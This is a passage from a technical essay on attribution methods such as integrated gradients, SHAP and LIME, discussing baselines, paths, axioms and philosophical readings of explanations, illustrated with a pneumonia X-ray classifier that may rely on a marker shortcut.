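| Layer-wise relevance propagation | As an ideal: a sum of terms that approximates the output | By looking at the resulting pictures | Interpretive |
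| Integrated gradients | Only relative to a reference input | By arguing for the method's properties | Postmodern |

"Logical positivist" here means that the explanation is a fact about the network that people can know completely. "Postmodern" means that there are only relations and differences, and no explanation of the single output. Mattioli and colleagues classed IG as postmodern because its scores are relative to a baseline, and because Sundararajan and colleagues defended it mainly with axioms and described their aim as understanding the network's input-output behaviour.

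Dependence on a baseline is a poor reason to call integrated gradients (IG) postmodern. A mountain's height is relative to sea level and a voltage is a difference between two points, yet both are ordinary facts. Plain gradients also depend on a convention, the units of the features, so the same reasoning would make them postmodern too. If a medical record gives age in months instead of years, the gradient for age shrinks to a twelfth, and age may fall below blood pressure in the ranking. The IG score stays the same because the difference in age from the baseline becomes twelve times as large.

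Like IG, SHAP compares the input with reference data, but they count it as realist because those data come from the training set. They allow that a fixed reference could put a method in another class if the reference were chosen for its usefulness, or on the basis of the model's training or human interpretation. IG with baselines from the training set is therefore realist too, so the label depends on the choice of baseline. Equally reasonable baselines can give different scores, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single number for reliance, but each score is still a fact about the network.

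The appeal to axioms is a better reason. Mattioli and colleagues regard it as an argument that the method is desirable, which is different from evidence that a particular explanation is correct. No axiom shows that ½ is the right score for a given marker. But some axioms, such as sensitivity (a), tie the scores to the network. The plain gradient violates sensitivity (a) in the saturation example, so there the "logical positivist" method is the one that misrepresents the network.

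Anyone with access to the network can check how its output changes with its input, so the aim of understanding this behaviour is much closer to constructive empiricism than to postmodernism. Mattioli and colleagues caution that they classified only the founding papers and that later work may justify a method on other grounds. This weakens their claim that using DeepLIFT in science, where researchers assume that a single output has an explanation, leads to contradictions. A radiologist who tests a method on films with known answers need not accept its inventors' philosophy.

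### Building a theory of a black box

Müller, Toborek and colleagues apply van Fraassen's position directly in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*. They treat a classifier as an object of scientific study, and their algorithm, CoBoT, builds a theory of it. The theory must agree with every observation so far, predict unseen cases well enough for its user, and be revisable when a new observation contradicts it.

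For each new case, CoBoT records the class that the network assigns and uses an attribution method, either IG or LIME, to find the most important features, up to a maximum number set by the user. CoBoT then draws a box around the case, a range of values for those features within which the theory predicts that class. It merges neighbouring boxes of the same class if the merged box overlaps no other box for the same features. If a later case falls into a box of a different class, CoBoT splits the box into its individual cases and merges again. A finished box can be read as a rule, such as "if feature 3 is between these values and feature 6 between those, the network predicts class B".

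Müller and colleagues tried CoBoT on three small neural networks trained on tabular data. With the best settings for each network, the theory gave the right class for 97% or 98% of held-out cases. The choice of attribution method made a large difference. On abalone (shellfish) data, the best theory built with LIME reached 98% and the best one built with IG reached 87%. On breast cancer data, IG reached 98% while LIME never got above 47%, because LIME gave no feature a positive score in 56% of cases. They recommend IG there, and in their view the best attribution method is the most practical one.

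These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because CoBoT finds the right set of boxes for a new case from an attribution for the class the network has already assigned. The prediction therefore uses part of the answer. In the abalone data, for example, all cases with one pair of important features belonged to a single class, so the pair alone was enough to identify the class.

Müller and colleagues' use of attributions is also in tension with their view of the network's reasoning. They include the attribution so that the boxes reflect the network's reasoning as well as its outputs, a property they call internal fidelity. But they consider the network's true reasoning unobservable, so they count internal fidelity among the practical virtues. Van Fraassen allowed scientists to choose between two empirically adequate theories by their usefulness, but a theory's usefulness is no reason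 to believe it. If IG and LIME pick different features and the choice between them is practical, a rule that mentions the marker is no evidence that the network used the marker, though an auditor could still use the rule to predict the network's outputs.

### A reading based on Barad

In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) go further than van Fraassen, who never doubted that observable things have their properties before anyone studies them. They draw on Karen Barad, who generalised the physicist Niels Bohr's view that what a quantum experiment shows depends on the measuring apparatus. Barad holds that the observer, the instrument and the object take shape together during measurement. Morreale and colleagues conclude that the network, the method, the person and the setting together produce an explanation of the network, which does not exist inside it beforehand.

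They criticise several attribution methods on these grounds. In their view, people treat heat maps of important pixels as a clear lens on an explanation that already exists, and SHAP as a mirror that reflects one with some distortion. They would rather have software show several explanations side by side. They describe such a tool for a music generator, but have not built or tested it. The generator's developer wants to know what the model treats as "sacred", so he or she varies the prompt and the training catalogue and compares how different listeners interpret the results.

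The analogy with quantum measurement fails in the most important respect, because computing IG scores leaves the network's weights unchanged, and two people who use the same network, input, baseline and number of steps get the same scores. People choose the question when they choose a baseline or an alteration, but the network then determines the result. Morreale and colleagues are right that talk of "revealing" an explanation hides these choices, and that somebody should be accountable for them. An audit report is therefore incomplete if it gives the marker's score without the baseline.

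They also suggest that an explanation becomes more credible when different methods repeatedly agree. This is true only if the methods could have disagreed. With the same baseline, IG and SHAP had to agree about AND and OR, so their agreement there is no evidence about whether erasing the marker would change the output. Agreement between an IG score and the result of actually erasing the marker is much stronger evidence.

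### The argument from success

The best-known argument for scientific realism is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. For attributions it runs as follows:

1. People who act on attributions often succeed. They alter a feature with a high score, and the output changes as they expected.
2. If attributions described nothing that the network does, this success would be an extraordinary coincidence.
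3. An account that needs no extraordinary coincidence is more credible than one that does.
4. So attributions probably describe, at least approximately, something that the network does.

The study of infection classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues fits this pattern, because swapping the highlighted markers changed the output far more than swapping random patches. The comparison with random patches is essential, since if swapping almost any patch had changed the output as much, the success of the highlighted ones would need no explanation. Finding out how often attributions beat such a comparison requires experiments on networks whose reliance is known.

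Van Fraassen replied to the original argument by saying that successful theories are the survivors of a harsh selection. Scientists drop theories that fail, so it is no miracle that the remaining ones work. Attributions go through a similar selection, since researchers are more likely to publish a heat map that led to a discovery than one that led nowhere. This can explain why the published examples succeed, but not why a method fixed in advance keeps succeeding on new networks. The premise that people often succeed with attributions therefore needs support from trials that report every case.

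Even such trials support a limited conclusion, because erasing the marker tests only whether the output depends on it. If the output tends to depend on the patches that score high, the attribution's success in these trials is no coincidence, whatever steps the network takes between input and output. The argument therefore supports realism about dependence but not claims about mechanism. Once an auditor has erased the marker from a film and seen the output fall, they no longer need the attribution for that film. Attributions are useful for choosing which of thousands of patches to test, and for the many films that nobody will test.

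Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a more ambitious realist case in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network by the steps of its internal computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can succeed on new data only because it has learned regularities in its training data, and that it develops internal structure as it learns them. They call an ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure its ur-explanation. On this view, researchers are looking for the ur-explanation, and the explanations they propose can be right or wrong.

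This lets them distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations $s_i$ it implies at each layer $i$ are also close to the network's actual activations $x_i$ on the data in question.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that some networks may have memorised answers or learned a collection of faulty rules of thumb. They also call it a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. Their claim that there is only one ur-explanation is also open to question. Morreale and colleagues cite a finding by Méloux and colleagues that a single method can produce several incompatible mechanistic explanations of the same network.

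Extending this case from mechanistic explanations to attributions requires a further argument. IG returns one number per feature and implies no intermediate activations, so there is nothing to compare with $x_i$. Even if every network contains an ur-explanation, the IG scores need not reflect it. Inferring a mechanism from the success of attributions would require showing that the scores change when the mechanism does. But IG scores provably stay the same when the mechanism changes and the function does not.

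### Same function, different mechanism

The theorem is implementation invariance, and it gives the following argument:

1. Two networks that compute the same function get the same IG scores for the same input and baseline.
2. Networks can compute the same function by different internal steps.
3. An observation that is equally probable under two hypotheses is no evidence for one over the other.
4. So IG scores cannot by themselves show which of these steps a network takes.

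Let $a$ be the scores, and let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be two mechanisms for one function, such as the two programs for OR. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the scores favour one hypothesis over the other, is

$$\frac{P(a \mid M_1)}{P(a \mid M_2)} = 1$$

The argument is sound, but it applies only to mechanisms that agree on every input. Rival hypotheses about a real network usually don't. A hypothesis $M$ about the kind of mechanism normally leaves the exact function $F$ open and makes some functions more probable than others. In that case

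$$P(a \mid M) = \sum_F P(a \mid F)\,P(F \mid M)$$

and the scores can favour one hypothesis. This happened with the second chemistry network of Sundararajan and colleagues, where identical scores for differently bonded atoms pointed to a flaw in the architecture. The scores were evidence about the mechanism because a network without the flaw would have computed a different function. The equation also shows the limit of such evidence. The scores depend on the mechanism only through the function, so they can never say more about it than complete knowledge of the function would.

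Someone who wants evidence of mechanism might use a method whose scores depend on the network's construction, such as DeepLIFT, but that dependence does not mean the scores describe the construction. Suppose an engineer inserts a layer that doubles every value and another that halves it again. This changes the network's steps but not the function it computes. If a method's scores for the marker changed after this edit, an auditor would learn nothing from the change about the network's reliance on the marker. Before reading such scores as evidence of mechanism, the auditor would need to know which differences in construction alter them.

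None of this counts against realism about dependence. If two networks compute the same function, erasing the marker affects both outputs in the same way, so a good measure of counterfactual dependence has to give them the same score. Their plain gradients are also the same. The "logical positivist" and "postmodern" methods do not differ on this point.

### What both readings can test

Anyone with access to the classifier can test counterfactual dependence by running it on a film with and without the marker. Realists and anti-realists both accept the results, and both can accept a generalisation that has held across many such runs. If they agree on how to erase the marker, they can agree on all the evidence about dependence and disagree only about mechanism.

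An auditor may test a classifier on 500 films and approve it for millions, which raises the objection that the evidence covers only the films tested. A claim about an untested film is less speculative than it sounds, because a deterministic network has a definite output for every film, with or without the marker, even if no one ever computes it. An anti-realist can treat the claim as a prediction and a realist can treat it as a description, but the same test would settle it for both.

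Realists and anti-realists may still differ over how far to extrapolate. Suppose an engineer finds a group of units inside the network that responds to the marker and raises the output for pneumonia. A realist may take this as a reason to expect false alarms at a hospital whose healthy patients carry the same marker. An anti-realist may want to see films from that hospital first. An auditor who can get the films doesn't have to take sides, but without them the dispute has practical consequences, because the engineer's finding may be the best evidence available.

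Mechanisms in a network are also less hidden than electrons in a detector. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can read every activation exactly, change any of them and repeat the experiment perfectly. Müller and colleagues call a network's reasoning unobservable, but that description fits only an auditor who can do no more than send films to a vendor and receive diagnoses, not someone who has the weights.

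Researchers who have a model's weights still have to posit what its activations represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the variables of the computation to subatomic particles, because researchers infer both from what they can observe. The claim that a group of units "detects the marker" posits such a variable. These labels can be wrong even when the measurements are right. Morreale and colleagues describe a case in which researchers labelled a group of learned features "Michael Jordan", although some of them responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. Switching off the group would show whether it affects an output, but not whether "Michael Jordan" describes it correctly.

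### Attributions as idealised models

A middle position between the realist and anti-realist readings is that an attribution is an idealised model, false in detail but informative. The standard example is the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas particles never interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. The law is accurate enough under those conditions, and its false assumption helps people see which factors matter.

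In *SIDEs* (2024), the philosopher Emily Sullivan examines this position, which is a response to critics such as Cynthia Rudin. Rudin argues that explanations of black-box models must be wrong and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan recounts Will Fleisher's defence of feature-importance methods against this kind of criticism. Fleisher argues that LIME's linear model, for example, is false but is an idealisation of the same type as the gas law, because it is simple, marks the features that make a difference, and directs attention to one causal pattern among the many in the network.

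Sullivan agrees that a simplification can be false and still be a good idealisation, but she does not accept that every useful-looking simplification is one. Her counterexample is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the national health institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while the model let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This simplification distorted a factor that affected the result, shifting the blame from motorways to farms, and the institute later removed it.

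Her test for telling idealisation from deception begins with the purpose of the explanation. The evaluator then asks which kind of idealisation suits this purpose, turns its standards into rules that an experiment can check, and finds out whether users understand what the explanation distorts. As a working hypothesis, Sullivan takes feature-importance methods to be minimalist idealisations, which may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. She considers two main rules. Let $b$ be the network, $e$ the simplified model, $X$ the set of input features and $I_e$ the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant:

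$$\text{Map:}\quad b(x) = e(x)\ \text{ for all } x$$

$$\text{Elimination:}\quad b(X \setminus Y) = b(X)\ \text{ for all } Y \subset I_e$$

The map rule requires the simplified model to give the same output as the network on every input. The elimination rule requires the network's output to stay the same when someone removes the features listed as irrelevant in the explanation. Either rule can be relaxed to require this only with some minimum probability. Sullivan thinks a relaxed rule may be good enough for finding faults in a model, but not for finding the actual reason for a decision.

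She concludes that LIME and SHAP fail as minimalist idealisations. In a comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the network in only about 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse. This is fairly direct evidence that the map rule fails. She knew of no experiment on the elimination rule and relies instead on work by Slack and colleagues, who built classifiers that hid their most important feature from both methods. Their result proves that the methods can miss a feature that someone deliberately hides, but it doesn't show how often they miss one in a network that nobody has rigged. An unrigged network is the more common case for a hospital, though perhaps not for a regulator.

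Sullivan did not assess IG, but IG can break the elimination rule. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input $(1,3)$, IG gives $x_2$ a score of zero, even though setting $x_2$ to its baseline value lowers the output from 1 to 0. SHAP avoids this mistake in this example because it splits the credit equally between the two features.

IG also fits the idea of an idealised model less neatly than LIME does. An exact IG score is a true statement about an average gradient. The simplification comes in when people read the scores as separate contributions and expect removing a feature to lower the output by its score. For the marker in AND and OR, this reading predicts an output of ½ after the marker is removed, but the true output is 0 for AND and 1 for OR. The error comes from ignoring the interaction between the marker and the shadow, just as the ideal gas law ignores interactions between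 particles. Physicists know at what pressures they can ignore those interactions, and can calculate a correction at other pressures. An auditor usually doesn't know this about a network and has to test whether the interactions are small.

Sullivan suggests using several methods together and treating each as a partial model. Chemists do this with two theories of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions, using each for what it does best. Using several methods also makes deception harder. Slack and colleagues found that an attack designed for LIME did not fool SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But someone would still have to decide how to weigh conflicting scores, and several explanations at once can confuse people. Sullivan therefore thinks this approach may suit engineers who audit models better than it suits the people affected by the models' decisions.

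### Beliefs, goals and scientific discovery

John Zerilli argues for explaining machines' decisions in terms of beliefs and goals, as people do with each other's decisions. If a loan officer turned down an applicant because she believed he could not repay, that belief explains her decision without any mention of her neurons. Likewise, one could say that the classifier takes the marker as a sign of pneumonia. On this view, an explanation need not describe the computation, and an attribution might supply the content of the belief.

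A belief should affect behavior in more than one situation. If the classifier treats the marker as a sign of pneumonia, it should give a healthy patient a higher probability of pneumonia when the marker is present. The OR classifier does this, but the AND classifier does not, because it responds to the marker only when there is also a shadow. The marker's attribution score is ½ for both classifiers. An auditor who wants to explain a diagnosis by what the classifier "believes" can start with the attribution for one film, but also needs to see how the classifier behaves on other films.

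*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) offers another defence, arguing that scientists can learn from attributions that only approximate a model. Critics usually ask how well an explanation matches the model. Oh holds that in science the relation between the explanation and the natural phenomenon the model was trained to predict matters as well, and he concentrates on that relation. An attribution that suggests a new hypothesis about a disease has succeeded if the hypothesis survives testing, provided that scientists acknowledge the attribution is approximate.

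Oh assumes that properly validated attributions can yield testable insights, which is much of what his critics dispute. Even if he is right about science, his defence doesn't apply to audits, because an attribution can identify what matters to the phenomenon while misrepresenting what the model uses. In Chen and colleagues' drug-response task, conditional SHAP found relevant genes by crediting ones that the model barely used. A biologist would welcome that result, but it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know what the model used.

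Computational reliabilism, an idea Oh takes from Juan Durán, is more useful for an audit. It holds that someone can have good reason to trust the result of a method they cannot follow in detail if the method has proved reliable in other ways. A doctor trusts a thermometer on this basis without knowing how its sensor works. For the auditor, the relevant reliability concerns $p^*$ and $h^*$, which are how often a high score picks out a feature the model relies on and how often it picks out one the model does not rely on.

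## How the choice of baseline and path changes the answer

The marker's IG score on a film depends on the baseline and on the path from the baseline to the film. The AND function, $f = x_1x_2$, shows this. As before, $x_1$ is the marker and $x_2$ is the shadow on the lung. We want to explain the film $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. The output is 0 for a film with neither feature, $(0,0)$, only the marker, $(1,0)$, or only the shadow, $(0,1)$. Any of these three could serve as the baseline, and the scores add up to 1 in each case.

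From the baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives each feature ½. From $(1,0)$, the marker never changes, so it scores 0. The gradient for the shadow equals $x_1$, which is 1 along the whole line, so the shadow scores 1. From $(0,1)$, the scores are reversed.

The path matters too, since IG is only one of the path methods. On a route $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline at $t = 0$ to the input at $t = 1$, feature $i$ gets the score

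$$A_i^\gamma = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

Suppose the path starts at $(0,0)$, raises the marker to 1 and only then raises the shadow. While the marker rises there is no shadow, so the output stays at 0 and the marker scores 0. The output rises only when the shadow does, so the scores are $(0,1)$. Curved paths give every split between this and $(1,0)$. On the path $(t^a, t^b)$ the marker scores $a/(a+b)$, so the feature that rises later gets more of the credit.

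| Baseline | Path | Marker | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | Straight line | ½ | ½ |
| $(1,0)$ | Straight line | 0 | 1 |
| $(0,1)$ | Straight line | 1 | 0 |
| $(0,0)$ | Marker first, then shadow | 0 | 1 |
| $(0,0)$ | Shadow first, then marker | 1 | 0 |

The network, the film and the output are the same in every row.

### What goes wrong with a simple baseline

In the second row the marker scores 0, although erasing it would take the output from 1 to 0. Any feature whose value equals its baseline scores 0. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a killer whale photograph, where IG with a black baseline leaves the black parts of the whale unmarked. On an X-ray, the same effect distorts the comparison between the marker and the lungs. The metal marker looks white, while a healthy lung is mostly air and looks dark. A black baseline therefore multiplies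 the average gradient of a marker pixel by a large number and that of a dark lung pixel by a small one. A white baseline does the reverse, and can leave the marker with no attribution.

A baseline is supposed to stand for missing information, but zero is often a meaningful value. The same article gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of all zeros, IG compares every patient with one whose blood sugar is fatally low. A patient whose level really was 0 would get a score of 0 for blood sugar, even though it was killing them.

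The points between the baseline and the input can be just as unrealistic. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for the function $x_1x_2^2$. At $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives the scores $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, compared with $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for $x_1x_2$. If each shadow is either present or absent, the two functions agree on every possible film, since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$. Their IG scores differ only because the path passes through partly present shadows. SHAP with the same fixed baseline gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for both functions, because it only switches features fully on or off.

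Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, isolated this effect using functions of two inputs. They moved a small bump in the function's output around a circle centred on the baseline and recorded the scores at $(1,1)$. The IG scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line, even though the bump stayed far from the input. The changed scores are correct as averages over the line, but an auditor would be wrong to read them as a description of the network's behaviour near the film.

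### Other baselines and what they assume

A blurred copy of the input can serve as the baseline instead of a black image. Using it assumes that an image's information lies in its detail, so pixels that differ from their neighbours get more attribution. Blurring changes a crisp metal marker a lot but may barely change a hazy patch of pneumonia, so a blurred baseline could exaggerate the marker's share of the attribution. Another option is the image furthest from the input within the valid range of pixel values. Every pixel then differs from its baseline value, but this baseline is close to a negative of the film and still contains much of the film's information.

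Using random noise as the baseline means treating a pixel with no information as one that could have any value. Some pixels will match the noise by chance and score close to zero, so users average the attributions over many random baselines. The baseline is then effectively a distribution, which users have to choose.

Expected gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues, usually takes the training data as this distribution, $D$:

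$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The software repeatedly draws a training example $x'$ and a random point on the line from $x'$ to the input, then averages the results. Lundstrom and colleagues show that versions of the axioms hold for distributions of baselines, and that the scores then add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over $D$. The baselines are real films, but the points between them and the input are still blends of two films.

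The method assumes that the training data are the right comparison, which is a problem for anyone looking for a common shortcut, because a feature's score falls as the feature becomes more common. Suppose that a share $p$ of films carry the marker and a share $q$ show a shadow, independently of each other. For AND at $(1,1)$, the marker's score is $(1-p)(1+q)/2$. If both shares are one half, the score is 0.375. With $q$ still at one half, it falls to 0.075 if 90% of films carry the marker. If every film does, it is 0, as AND's average reliance on the marker was.

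In *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel (2026) says the scores should explain why the model gave this output instead of a neutral one. For a regression, the neutral output is the average outcome, the best guess about a case one knows nothing about. His method uses real inputs with near-neutral outputs as baselines and averages IG over them, with weights that make their average output exactly neutral. It assumes that users want this comparison and that the data contain enough near-neutral inputs.

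Fixing the baseline's output fixes only the total that the attributions must add up to, so the split between features can still vary. The three baselines for AND all had an output of 0 and still led to three different answers. Hentschel acknowledges this and uses the frequency of inputs in the data to choose the split. In one of his examples, the model is $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$ with two independent, normally distributed features, and the neutral output is 2. Expected gradients and his method give attributions with the same total for every input. Averaged over a million inputs, however, expected gradients gives each feature about 0, while his method gives 0.44 and −0.44. He therefore calls expected gradients biased, but it is biased only if the goal is to estimate the quantity his method computes. For AND, where real films get outputs of 0 or 1 and never one near the average, his weights reproduce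 expected gradients exactly.

Hentschel also considers an audit that must record a single baseline. From all the inputs with a neutral output, he suggests choosing the one closest to the average of the data, though he concedes that it may be unlike any real case.

### New paths and weightings in 2026

Many of the newer variants aim to remove noise from the maps. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path for this purpose. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) break the difference between the image and the baseline into simple patterns and introduce the large ones before the small ones. They report cleaner maps and better benchmark results than earlier path methods. Their path is optimal in that it keeps as much of the image as possible at each level of complexity. They note that this does not make the scores faithful,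 and that IG's straight-line path was not derived from a guarantee of faithfulness either.

The order in which the path adds features affects how credit is split between the marker and the lung shadow. If a small marker is part of the fine detail, it is added late. A marker added after the shadow gets all the credit under AND and none under OR. A cleaner map may therefore give the marker quite a different share, but being cleaner is no reason to prefer that share.

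Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight line but change how each step is shared out. Their method, ERIG, divides the change in output at each step by the weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is the input gradient of feature $i$ and a larger $\tau$ makes the shares more equal. On average, ERIG was about 47 times as stable under tiny changes to the image as the next-best method, and about 24% better at placing its scores on the object in the picture. On three tests that remove or restore pixels in order of their scores, its average lead was only 0.44%, and its results largely overlapped with those of the strongest rival.

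Almost all of this gain is in stability and appearance, and it seems to come with a drawback, because the formula's weights are never zero, even for a feature with no gradient. If we add to AND a third feature that the function ignores and set $\tau = 3$, a value that worked well on several of the paper's image networks, ERIG gives the ignored feature about 0.30 and the marker and the shadow about 0.35 each. These scores depend on the scale of the gradients, but for any $\tau$ the ignored feature gets a positive score, which violates sensitivity (b), whereas IG gives it 0. A method that always shared the total equally among the pixels would be extremely stable but would provide no information about what the network uses.

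Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, replaces the path through single images with a path through distributions of images, which starts from broad noise and gradually concentrates around the input. In the bump experiment, Reveal-IG still reacted when the bump crossed the line, but less than IG did. On 1,000 photographs, it ranked first or second on every measure.

The measures differ in how much they bear on reliance. One tests counterfactual dependence by checking whether the summed scores of a random set of pixels predict the change in output when those pixels are removed. On a standard image network, IG's correlation was only 0.02, and Reveal-IG did much better. Another measure is the share of positive scores that falls on the object. This would give a low rating to a correct map of a network that relies on something in the background, such as a marker in the corner of a film. In a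 third test, Murphy and Shrestha replaced pixels with blurred ones, although they had computed the IG scores against a baseline of zeros. This mismatch may partly explain IG's poor result there.

### Whether the axioms settle it

If reasonable axioms allowed only one method, the auditor would not have to choose a path. The four axioms in the original uniqueness claim allow more than one method, because they admit paths that double back. For AND, one such path goes once round the square, from $(0,0)$ through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to $(0,0)$, and then reaches $(1,1)$ through $(1,0)$. This path gives the marker a score of −1 and the shadow a score of 2, although adding a marker never lowers the output.

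The extra axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues introduced forbids the −1, but for AND it still allows any split from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$.

Symmetry requires the marker and the shadow to get ½ each, because they play the same role in AND and change by the same amount between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. But symmetry doesn't determine the split when the amounts differ. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a path on which each feature moves in proportion to $t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$. Features that change equally move together, so the path satisfies symmetry. At the input $(1, \tfrac12)$, however, it gives the two features of AND 0.4 and 0.1, while IG gives them 0.25 each.

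Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with an axiom that requires scores to stay the same when an input's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single path that never turns back, only IG satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. The result does not rule out SHAP with a fixed baseline, which averages over several paths. They prefer a single path because it takes the least computation, but that has no bearing on which method's scores are right.

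Their other sets of axioms single out IG without restriction to single paths. One set specifies how to divide credit for a product of powers. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, with both features raised from 0 to 2, IG gives $x_1$ a hundred times as much credit as $x_2$, while SHAP gives them equal credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider equal credit naive, given the function's structure. Someone who wants to know what happens when a feature is removed could reasonably disagree, since removing either one makes the output 0.

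Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness theorem for SHAP with a fixed baseline, using different axioms. They also point out that the classic uniqueness theorem for Shapley values does not determine which of the many versions of SHAP to use. The axioms therefore describe the properties each method satisfies, and a user still has to decide which properties suit the purpose. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn similarly think it unlikely that a single best method exists, and note that in cost sharing no method can have every desirable property.

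None of these theorems helps with the baseline. IG satisfies its axioms from $(0,0)$, from $(1,0)$ and from $(0,1)$.

### Disagreement in practice

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about the same prediction. Data scientists who faced such conflicts tended to settle them with ad hoc rules of thumb.

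Part of this disagreement comes from comparing methods that measure different things, such as a plain gradient and a score relative to a baseline. Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo avoided this problem by giving IG and SHAP the same baseline. They proved that the two methods agree on any sum of functions of single features, and on simple products such as AND. They then trained neural networks on 10,000 simulated cases with five or eight features and compared the two methods' scores at 100 points. They found the differences "not excessively big" and concluded that users could choose whichever method was more convenient.

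This is reassuring for small tables of data, but it may not extend to images. Murphy and Shrestha plotted the scores of several methods over two-dimensional landscapes. IG and SHAP gave similar results for simple functions but differed more as the functions became more intricate. An image classifier is probably more like the intricate functions.

### Whether a relative score states a fact

A sceptic can turn the first three rows of the table into an argument:

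1. The same network and film get the scores (½, ½), $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$, depending on the baseline.
2. Nothing in the network makes one of these baselines the right one.
3. If a score stated a fact about the network, it would not change with the auditor's choice of baseline.
4. So the scores state no fact about the network.

The second premise is true, but the third is false, because each row gives scores for a different comparison. The marker's score of 1 from $(0,1)$ measures how much it contributes to the difference between this film and the same film without it. Its score of 0 from $(1,0)$ measures its contribution to the difference between this film and one that also has the marker. Both scores are true of the same network. Ordinary explanations also depend on what is being compared. Van Fraassen observed that someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why Adam did instead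 of Eve, or why he chose the apple instead of another fruit. These questions have different answers, and both answers can be true.

Hentschel applies the same idea to lending. To explain why a bank's model rejected an application when it accepted others, he uses the accepted applications as the reference. Similarly, an auditor might ask why the network reported pneumonia on this X-ray when it clears other patients. The baselines are then the films with an output of 0. If 90% of all films carry the marker and, independently, half show a shadow, the marker scores 0.14 and the shadow 0.86. An auditor who suspects a shortcut asks instead whether the network would still have reported pneumonia without the marker. The baseline for that question is $(0,1)$, and the marker scores 1.

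The baseline alone determines the scores only when the input differs from it in a single feature. From $(0,1)$, every path that never turns back attributes the whole change in output to the marker, so the score does not depend on the method. From $(0,0)$, two features differ, and the last two rows of the table show that the split between them can still be anything. A score of ½ then describes how the network responds as the marker and the shadow fade in together at the same rate, which few people would set out to ask.

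The reply to the sceptic therefore succeeds, but it weakens the case for using IG. When the contrast determines the answer, the auditor hardly needs IG, because comparing the network's outputs on the film with and without the marker gives the same number. IG adds information when many features change at once, but its answer then depends on the path.

An auditor who relies on an attribution has to state the contrast as an actual input or population. An image network always receives some image, so "compared with no information" is not a contrast for it. The audit report should also name the path, or the method that implies it, whenever more than one feature differs from the baseline. The auditor has to choose the contrast based on the decision at stake, before looking at any scores. Otherwise a vendor could choose $(1,0)$ as the baseline, truthfully report that the marker scored 0, and leave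 the reader to conclude that the network ignores the marker.

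## What the impossibility theorems prove

Even a clearly stated contrast can hide how a network behaves near the film. Suppose a classifier's output depends only on the brightness $x$ of the marker:

$$f(x) = 4x(1 - x)$$

The baseline is a film without the marker, $x = 0$, and the actual film has $x = 1$. The output is 0 in both cases, so by completeness, IG must score the marker 0. Yet the slope at $x = 1$ is −4, and dimming the marker by a tenth raises the output from 0 to 0.36. Another path would also give 0, because only one feature changes.

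In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues generalised examples of this kind into a theorem about all complete and linear methods, including IG and SHAP. They conclude that such methods "can provably fail to improve on random guessing" when people use them to infer a model's behaviour. The theorem is narrower than the claim people sometimes cite it for, that IG is no better than a coin toss.

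### Attribution as a statistical test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its value in the film and the other features stay fixed. This is counterfactual dependence within a limited range around the film. Let $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$ be two possible answers, such as "the output stays flat" and "the output falls as the marker gets brighter". The null hypothesis is that the model belongs to $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$, the set of models that behave like $g^{(0)}$ in this range. The alternative is that it belongs to $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$, the set that behaves like $g^{(1)}$.

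The auditor sees only the scores $\Phi(f)$ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(\Phi(f))$. The rule $h$ can be anything: a threshold, a comparison between features or a coin toss. Two numbers measure how good it is:

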